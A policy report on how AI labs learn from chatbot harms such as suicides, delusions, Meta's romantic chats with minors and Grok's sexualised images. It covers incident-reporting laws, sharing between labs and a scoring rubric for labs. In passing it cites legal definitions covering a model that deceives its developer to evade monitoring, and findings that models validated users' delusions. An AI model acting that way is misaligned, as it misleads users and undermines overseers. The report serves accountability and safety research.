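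| Usage data overrules testers | Leaders will give safety evidence enough weight | Keep user preference data out of severe-risk decisions, and record every overruled objection | Moderate |
| Users' protests bring back a withdrawn model | A lab can quickly remove a dangerous model | Rehearse a withdrawal, and decide in advance who may reverse it | Mostly analogy |
| The threshold for telling the police is too high | The lab has set its capability thresholds correctly | Re-examine models that fell just short whenever a threshold changes | Analogy |

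The evidence on long conversations is strong because Salmani and Lewis tested weapons requests directly. But their models were fairly small and lacked the classifiers a lab would add. The result is therefore a reason to run the test on a commercial product, but it doesn't predict how that product would do.

The finding about flags also applies almost directly to other risks, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for self-harm did not send conversations to human reviewers. A lab that relies on monitoring to control another risk should check that people review flagged conversations and act on them. It could plant 100 realistic conversations about weapons without telling the reviewers which they are, then record how many the reviewers read, how soon, and what they do. Even if the reviewers handled all 100 correctly, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

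Returning users are an equally direct concern, because someone OpenAI bans for seeking weapons advice can also try to register again. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to detect violations of their usage policies and act on them quickly, but a ban provides much less protection than it seems to if the person can return with another email address.

The case for carrying over the lesson about usage data is weaker. OpenAI admits that it gave too much weight to users' approval when it released the sycophantic update, but it made that decision under looser rules than those for weapons. A lab could search its past severe-risk reviews for cases where managers overruled a tester and compare their reasons. If it finds none, it should check whether the testers were free to object.

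GPT-4o's return within days of its first removal shows that a lab can struggle to keep a popular model offline. *Deployment corrections* (2023) argued that developers need contingency plans for dangerous models that pass their pre-release checks. OpenAI would presumably resist protests much more firmly if a model were helping people make weapons. But by then hospitals and other businesses might depend on the model, and their objections would be harder to ignore than those of users attached to GPT-4o. Rehearsing a withdrawal would show which customers need a substitute ready.

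Thresholds are the loosest comparison in the table. A referral threshold concerns how dangerous a person seems, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so OpenAI's setting its referral threshold too high is very little evidence about its capability thresholds. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, which is more cautious than its old referral rule. That caution is practical for a handful of models a year, but it would not be for a billion users.

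Most labs could start making these checks without rewriting their frameworks. OpenAI already allows for retrospectives, Meta's reviewers consider reported incidents, and Google weighs the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic could add a page to its next risk report. Before each major release, the consumer safety team would send the framework's owners a list of recent findings, and the owners would reply to each in writing with either a test result or a reason it doesn't apply.

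## Reporting incidents to governments and other labs

A lab can learn from an incident and fix its own products, but other labs' users benefit only if those labs learn from it too. California, New York and the European Union now require AI companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. These laws define an incident so differently that a company might have to report a death to European officials but not to its home state.

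### What the laws require

| Law | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year, from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
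| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 August 2025 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

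- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

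If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

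New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhaul of it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. But the 72-hour reporting period starts as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine calls both state laws possible "prime targets" under a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

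The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers more products than its title, "Companion chatbots", suggests. It applies to any AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity are exempt. ChatGPT would probably not qualify for that exemption, because so many people confide in it.

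Operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state will post the data online. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in distress and when a chatbot gets better at offering help. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts using evidence-based methods, but it excludes those measurements from the report, so the state may never receive the most useful data.

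Europe's reporting duty is much broader. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health (quoted in the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on a related duty).

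The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's inputs and outputs, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses.

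The Act's reporting duty is binding, although the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the meantime, the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

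### Three cases

| Case | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 243 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suicide after months of conversation | No | No | No, but crisis referrals enter the yearly total | Probably, within 10 days |
| Mass shooting by a user whose account the lab had banned | No | No | No | Possibly, within 10 days |
| Theft of a model's weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if death or bodily injury results | No | Yes, within 5 days |

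By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times before his suicide. Under SB 243, a case like his could add dozens of referrals to the total a company reports each year, but the report would not include the death.

In Europe, the code requires a company to report even a single death if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model's involvement led directly or indirectly to the death. That is a lower standard than a court would apply, and a lab could report a death while disputing that it was responsible. But a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to avoid writing down a suspicion. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. The Commission could help by listing facts that always require a report, such as a transcript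 in which the model gave a suicidal user information about methods.

The American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell below the casualty threshold, but even a much larger shooting probably wouldn't count, because the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that discusses violence with someone who then uses ordinary guns does none of these. The 24-hour rule would not have required OpenAI to call the police either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

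Under the European code, whether the company should report the deaths depends on what the model did. It should report them if the model encouraged the attack or helped to plan it. If the model only received alarming messages and managers decided not to act on them, the company could argue that the failure was human and that the model's involvement did not lead to the deaths. The code's reporting commitment has no geographic limit, but it is unclear whether European officials would expect a report about a shooting in Canada.

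If thieves copied a lab's most capable model, neither American law would require the lab to report it until somebody was hurt. By then the authorities would have lost their best chance to prevent the harm. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that includes thefts causing property loss, but it determines which employees are protected, not what the company must report. The European code explicitly covers the theft of model weights.

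### Why most consumer harms fall outside

The American definition excludes consumer cases in several ways. A single death falls below the threshold, many separate deaths do not count as one incident, and ordinary conversation is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which includes most information about suicide methods.

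A narrow definition makes sense partly because an emergency office that received thousands of reports about distressed users might miss the one about a biological weapon. California also has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243. But SB 243 requires companies to report totals and protocols instead of individual cases, so neither law gives a state agency an account of what went wrong before a particular death.

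Mengesha and colleagues write that the European definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. A delusion that passes without treatment might not meet the standard for serious harm to health, however much it harmed the person. The duty to report falls on the company that provides the model, so a company that builds a companion app on another company's model would usually have no duty under this part of the Act. Signatories of the code must still tell such companies and their users how to report incidents to the signatories.

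Despite these gaps, the code requires signatories to investigate serious incidents "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment", a connection that the labs' own safety frameworks rarely make. It also lists public mental health among the examples signatories should draw on when identifying systemic risks. A lab that signed the code would therefore find it hard to justify treating a series of suicides linked to chatbots as irrelevant to its assessment of severe risks.

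Outsiders can't easily tell whether labs comply. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the Act go to different parts of the European system, and that no one is required to combine or publish them. A family could learn from a newspaper that their child's case met the definition and still not know whether the company had reported it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

US federal law does not require companies to report deaths linked to chatbots, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand information from them. On 11 September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they enforce age limits, and how they test and monitor for harm, especially to children, before and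 after release.

The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study mainly produces confidential answers from companies, which staff may later summarise in a public report. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, long after the companies had replaced the models they were asked about.

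The answers could be useful sooner if the FTC used them to decide whom to investigate. Its staff could also compare how seven companies monitor the same harm, which no single lawsuit allows. But the inquiry collects information only once and does not require the companies to report later deaths to the FTC. It also left out Anthropic and many smaller companion apps.

### Sharing between labs

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AI labs could easily repeat this failure to share warnings. They train their models in similar ways, so a false explanation that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may well get past another's.

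The main body for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum focuses on large-scale risks to public safety and national security. In its report on members' safety frameworks, it describes a growing consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

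Consumer harms therefore seem to fall outside the Forum's main work, though some of the lessons could fit within it. A way past a safeguard is a vulnerability whether the user wants information about suicide or explosives. The Forum's report also notes that some developers look for emerging risks, for example by studying how people use released models, and that this helps uncover less obvious sources of extreme risk. Members could probably share findings about long conversations or banned users who return without changing the Forum's purpose. Character.AI and xAI, whose products did badly in the simulated suicidal crises, are not members.

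Two examples suggest that companies can share information about consumer harms. In 2024, Meta, Snap and TikTok joined Thrive, a programme through which companies alert each other to graphic content about suicide and self-harm. Thrive matches digital fingerprints of known images and videos, which would be little help with private conversations. A better precedent is the 2025 exchange in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic found that models from both companies sometimes validated the delusions of simulated users. A lab could send others a description of a failure, a set of rewritten test conversations and the measured effect of its fix, without sending anything a user wrote.

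Mengesha explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that labs have weak incentives to report incidents to governments and other labs. The lab that reports bears most of the burden, while its rivals and the public get much of the benefit. He also argues that current safety policies lack explicit triggers and response plans for serious psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable groups after sustained use.

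Mengesha proposes a registry in which a public authority sets out scenarios and each company files a plan in advance, stating what would trigger action, what it would do, and what resources it would commit. One scenario might be a sudden rise in reports of delusions after a model update. Each lab would have to state how many reports would make it withdraw the update, and whom it would tell. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could lose a financial bond. The idea has had no real test with labs, and a company could choose triggers it never expected to reach, but the registry would still quickly show which labs had no plan.

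### Designing a better system

Two American reporting systems are useful precedents. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others voluntarily send it accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before adding reports to a public database. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires medical-device manufacturers to report within 30 days if information reasonably suggests that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury.

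It makes sense that reporting is voluntary for pilots but mandatory for medical device manufacturers. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, so pilots have a reason to report. A company gains very little by reporting that its product may have contributed to a death. Labs should therefore be required to report deaths and serious injuries that their chatbots may have contributed to, the standard the FDA uses for devices. Engineers and the people who review flagged conversations should have a separate, voluntary channel for reporting problems that their managers might prefer not to hear about.

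The reporting system should cover near misses too. Medical device manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was harmed. Applying that rule literally to chatbots would produce far too many reports. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to just 1% of the 1.35 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI would have to file 13,500 reports a week. A better rule would require an individual report for each new kind of failure and regular totals for known ones. The FDA already lets manufacturers summarise many similar malfunctions together.

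Some secrecy is necessary, but too much prevents others from learning from the reports. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that since 2016 the FDA had accepted at least 1.1 million reports of medical device problems into a database that the public could not see. Doctors who searched the public database were getting badly incomplete results. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the data. For chatbots, the authority could keep transcripts and any details of how users got past safeguards confidential, but publish a short anonymised account of each type of failure and totals for each company.

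The body that receives incident reports should not also punish the people who make them. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and NASA took over the following year. AI companies need a similarly independent investigator with much stronger powers, including the power to obtain logs and interview staff, and the National Transportation Safety Board is the obvious model.

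*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes giving private auditors deep access to confidential information and having them carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. The proposal explicitly covers addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Private auditors could probably start sooner than a new government agency, but a company that pays its auditor may influence it, as the paper acknowledges. A public body seems better suited to investigating deaths.

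### Objections

Users who have died can't consent to a report, and their conversations may contain secrets about living people. Removing the name may not help much, since an age, a town and a date are often enough to identify someone whose death was in the news. SB 243 bans all personal information from the reports it requires, which protects users but makes it impossible to examine a case. A less drastic solution would be to send the investigator a summary first and the transcript only on request. Families should be able to comment before anything becomes public, but not to stop the confidential report, because other users may still be in danger.

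Too many weak reports would also make the useful cases hard to find. Tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users would probably die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on anyone, so a rule shouldn't cover every death of a recent user. A report should require some evidence from the conversation or from people who knew the user. Even a large number of reports can be manageable. The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, though it warns that they can't establish how often a device causes harm. The European code also lets companies save work by combining similar incidents that occur close together, but each combined report should still state how many people were involved.

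Companies are likely to object most strongly that litigants could use their reports against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but whether this will hold in practice is uncertain. California exempts reports from public records requests, but a plaintiff may still be able to get the company's own copy in discovery.

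American device law contains a stronger protection. Private litigants generally can't use a hospital's mandatory report about a device as evidence in a civil case, unless the hospital knew that the report contained false information. Manufacturers do not get this protection. Extending it to labs would make candid reports easier to write and would disadvantage plaintiffs fairly little, if it covered only the report and left the logs, test results and internal messages open to discovery. A lab that knowingly filed a false report, or failed to file one on time, should lose the protection.

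## Checking whether a lab has learned

Governments will keep most incident reports confidential, so outsiders need other evidence to tell whether a lab has learned from an incident. Six questions cover most of the learning cycle.

### A test for one incident

| Question | 1 point | 2 points | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the lab find the failure before the press or a court did? | The lab says it did | A dated record confirms it | Internal messages or logs, from discovery or an audit |
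| Did it publish a cause? | It admits a general weakness | It explains this failure and the decisions behind it | A post-incident review |
| Did it add a test and report the results? | It says it added one | It reports results for at least two successive models | System cards |
| Did a release rule change? | It makes a promise or limits who can use a feature | It publishes a condition that would stop a release | A release policy, with an example of its use |
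| Did the fix hold when outsiders tried it? | Results are mixed | Outsiders rarely reproduce the failure | An independent test run after the fix |
| Did the lesson spread? | It reached the lab's other products | It also reached other labs | Release notes and shared test sets |

A zero means the evidence points to "no" or, for the second question, that no published cause is known. A question mark means the public record doesn't settle the answer. The difference matters because a lab may have done good work without publishing it. The points add up to a minimum score out of 12, and adding two more for each question mark gives the maximum.

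The fifth question should carry the most weight, because a lab that fixes a fault without publicizing it does more for its users than one that publishes an excellent review and then releases a model with the same fault.

Outsiders may struggle even to find out whom to ask for the missing documents. For *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. None of the sites identified who on the company's staff, management or board was accountable for responsible AI.

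### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quoted a passage permitting the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

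Meta confirmed the document was authentic. It removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, called them erroneous, and admitted it had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. It declined to release the revised rules. Deleting the passages was necessary, but Meta has not explained how an "error" got past so many reviewers, and the same reviewers could approve another one. Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm (The Decoder, 2025).

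Some Meta employees had objected much earlier. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters story, describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained through discovery and filed in January 2026. The headline is misleading because the claim came from the state, not the court. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that letting adults create romantic characters under the age of 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Meta's global safety head agreed that staff should push to block it. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that the AI leadership had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

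None of the cited messages came from Zuckerberg. In one, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg giving the right instructions. The messages are therefore weak evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted, but they strongly suggest that safety staff had identified the danger more than a year before the press did.

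On 23 January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps while it developed a version for teens (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant. In July, Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's chat with the assistant suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October, it let parents see the topics their children had raised in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

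New Mexico also won a court order against Meta. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge noted that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers misused its chatbots, even though it had spent much of the trial describing how they get round its safety tools. He called such misuse foreseeable and ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such interactions with a minor.

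The order is a clearer rule than anything Meta has published. But it covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the measures, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS. Teenagers' legal protection depends on which state they live in. New Mexico's attorney general told Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that Meta's later settlement with other states lacked a similar ban.

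### xAI's companions and the Grok images

In July 2025, xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character whose behaviour became more sexualised the longer a user talked to it. Apple's app store rated the app for ages 12 and over. Liao and colleagues tested Grok in simulated suicidal crises, and it did badly, but they used its default mode, so their results don't show how Ani would respond to a suicidal teenager.

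The image scandal began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These totals are approximate because the group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, but the scale is not in serious doubt.

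On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images, but it left the same abuse available to anyone who paid, and people could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. California opened an investigation the same day, and nine days later 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action from xAI, as Bloomberg Government reported. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still often produced sexualised images of real people, even when told that the person had not consented.

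The images harmed people who may never have used Grok. A test that measured only a chatbot's effects on its own user would have missed this harm.

### What Google and Anthropic have published

Google's rules for the Gemini app prohibit instructions for suicide and self-harm. The company's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, compared the model with its predecessor on broad measures such as content safety, tone and unjustified refusals. It gave no separate result for conversations with suicidal or delusional users, so an average could hide a decline in how the model handles them.

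In March 2026, a family sued Google, alleging that Gemini had driven a man to attempt a mass-casualty attack and then to kill himself. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. This defence resembles OpenAI's in the Raine case and has the same weakness.

Anthropic has published much more detail. In December 2025, it reported how often its models responded appropriately in tests about suicide and self-harm:

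| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 73% | 70% |

The second test used conversations that users had shared through Claude's feedback button. It is a good example of turning real failures into a test, and Anthropic published its scores, which were quite unflattering. But the company ran and graded both tests itself, and it did not publish a score at which it would stop a release.

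Outside evidence on newer models is mixed for both companies. Liao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 fully recognised the danger in every conversation where the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan. When the user was explicitly planning to die, it fully recognised the danger in only 77% of conversations, compared with 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude still gave far fewer harmful replies overall. The automated judge may have applied a stricter standard to the more explicit conversations, but Anthropic should check whether Claude is worse at recognising the danger when it is greatest.

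### Scoring six companies

The table scores one failure at each company. Anthropic has no publicly documented death comparable to those linked to the other companies, so its failure is a weakness it found in its own tests.

| Company and failure | Found first | Cause | Test | Release rule | Fix held | Spread | Minimum to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Adam Raine's death | ? | 1: admitted weakness in long chats | 2: results in system cards | 1: new standard tests, no published pass mark | 1: better replies, but missed alerts | ? | 5 to 9 |
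| Character.AI: Sewell Setzer's death | ? | 0 | ? | 1: no open-ended chat for minors | 0: harmful replies in simulated crises | ? | 1 to 7 |
| Google: death alleged in the Gemini lawsuit | ? | 0 | ? | ? | 1: middling results in simulated crises | ? | 1 to 9 |
| Meta: romantic chats with minors | 2: staff warnings in 2024 | 0 | ? | 1: characters paused for teenagers | ? | 1: pause covers all its apps | 4 to 8 |
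| xAI: sexualised images of real people | ? | 0 | ? | 1: limits on editing photographs | 0: reporters still obtained images | 0: first limit missed the Grok app | 1 to 5 |
| Anthropic: weak replies in long suicide tests | 1: its own account | 0 | 2: results for successive models | ? | 1: few severe failures, many minor ones | ? | 4 to 8 |

The ranges overlap too much to support a full ranking. Google's range is the widest because so little is public. Google's true score could be as low as xAI's minimum or as high as OpenAI's maximum.

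The total score needs careful reading. Half of Meta's four points, for example, come from finding the problem early, which makes its slow response harder to excuse. The public knows about those early warnings only because a state sued. Any similar messages at other companies remain private.

The score also depends on which incident is used. OpenAI would get two points for cause if the table used its sycophantic update of April 2025, because it published a review. A company could look good by choosing the incident it handled best, so an outsider should score several and focus most on the worst.

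### How long the changes took

| Change | First known harm or warning | Public exposure | Change took effect | Time before exposure | Time after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | February 2024, death | October 2024, lawsuit | 25 November 2025 | 8 months | 13 months |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | 11 April 2025, death | 26 August 2025, lawsuit | 29 September 2025 | 4.5 months | 1 month |
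| Meta pauses AI characters for teenagers | January 2024, staff warning | April 2025, press report | 23 January 2026 | 15 months | 9 months |
| X limits Grok's editing of real people | Late December 2025, images | Early January 2026, press reports | 14 January 2026 | About 1 week | Under 2 weeks |

Dawn dates Sewell Setzer's death to February 2024. A later lawsuit concerns a girl in Colorado who died in November 2023 after using Character.AI. Counting from her death would lengthen the first gap by three months. The start date of any such calculation can move earlier as more families come forward.

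The end date depends on what counts as the fix. Character.AI announced new suicide-prevention features when Garcia sued, so if those count, its delay after exposure was zero. Meta's delay would fall from nine months to four if its August 2025 changes counted. It seems fairest to report both the first response and the first change that would have prevented the original failure, since a company can respond within hours without solving the problem.

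The time before exposure doesn't show how long a company ignored a known problem. OpenAI may not have known of Adam Raine's death until his parents contacted it or sued. Meta's 15 months are more damaging because they are counted from a warning by its own staff.

Grok's failure was different because anyone could see the images on X. The public quickly learned of the problem and X responded within weeks, although the fix was poor. Conversations with a companion chatbot are private, so months can pass before anyone outside the company can complain.

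### What timing shows about motive

In October 2025, Meta announced that it was building controls to let parents switch off their teenagers' chats with AI characters. It then paused the characters the week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The trial may have prompted the pause, or engineers may have concluded that pausing the characters was safer than leaving them available until the controls were ready. Both explanations could be true, since lawyers may have asked for the pause to start sooner.

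OpenAI's new police referral criteria raise the same difficulty, since work on them may have begun before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A company's lawyers may also delay an announcement that its engineers are ready to make.

A lawsuit can't have caused a change that a company had already finished when it learned of the suit. If the change came later, then to tell whether the suit caused it, an outsider needs to know when work began, who approved the budget, and whether the launch date moved. Rejected proposals are especially informative. The March 2024 messages suggest that Meta's staff asked for parental controls 19 months before the company announced them for its characters. If the messages are accurate, Meta can't explain the delay by saying nobody had thought of the idea.

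A company's motive for making a change matters little to a teenager the change protects, but it matters more for predicting what the company will do next. A company that acts only under public pressure will probably leave hidden failures alone. The best evidence of learning would be a serious failure that the lab fixed before anyone outside knew about it. Outsiders almost never see these cases unless the lab publishes them or lets them investigate.

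### Independent audits and indexes

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can provide. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more confidential information and has them examine the organisation as well as its models. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

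An auditor would probably need Level 2 access to answer the first and fourth questions in the test, because the answers are in internal messages and release decisions. The proposal lets auditors choose their own criteria, so a company couldn't limit the audit to its best-handled incident. Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, such as when the company replaced its model.

Under Meta's settlement with the states, an independent auditor will test the company's compliance and report every year for five years. But the terms that Meta (2026) lists concern Facebook and Instagram features such as time limits and notifications, and none covers chatbots. The auditor could therefore report full compliance without checking whether Meta's AI characters are safe.

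The New Mexico order covers chatbots. It requires Meta to file a progress report in the public court record twice a year for five years, though the period can pause during an appeal. Meta will write these reports itself. The state had also asked for a child safety monitor, but the judge criticised the request as vague about what the monitor would measure and what would count as compliance. An AI auditor also needs a standard to check against, such as "no romantic replies in 1,000 test conversations with accounts registered to 15-year-olds".

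Public indexes need less access than audits, but they reveal less. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indexes included a "current harms" category, which relied largely on benchmark scores and published safeguards. These help readers compare models, but they don't show whether a particular incident led to a test and a release rule. Common Sense Media's testers use the actual products, so its risk ratings are closer to what a parent needs. In 2025 it rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "high risk", but a rating can't show whether the company already knew about the faults.

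An index of how well companies learn from incidents would be fairly easy to produce. Its editors could choose three incidents per company, apply the six questions, and send each company the draft, inviting it to replace the question marks with evidence. They should publish the reason for every score, because two careful people could easily disagree about whether a result is "mixed".

### Does publishing less mean learning less?

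Labs often respond to criticism by saying they continuously improve their products. They can also fairly argue that a company may learn a lot without publishing it. Privacy, litigation and the risk of helping people get around safeguards are good reasons to withhold details.

Meta's staff knew more about the dangers than the company had published, but that knowledge did not prevent the problem, so an assurance that a lab is learning internally isn't enough. A lab's models can also get worse over time, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.1 on two mental health tests.

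Outsiders can check the claim by repeating tests, even if the lab publishes nothing. If Google is learning quietly, Gemini's results should improve from one version to the next. Liao and colleagues found at least five harmful behaviours in 43 of their 120 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a later version had only 24 such conversations out of 120 under the same conditions, the drop would probably not be due to chance, but a drop to 37 easily could be. The researchers have released their data and code, so another group could run the comparison.

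The existing results give the labs' argument only modest support. Among the four general chatbots in that study, the two from companies that publish detailed suicide and self-harm tests did best. Publishing may encourage better work, or companies with good results may be more willing to publish them, but four products are too few to tell which. Gemini also did much better than Grok, so publishing little doesn't mean a company has done nothing.

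For each serious failure, labs could publish the date they found it, the layer that failed, the test they added, and the first model that passed. This would answer most of the open questions without revealing transcripts or exploitable weaknesses. A lab that really improves continuously should already have all four in its records.
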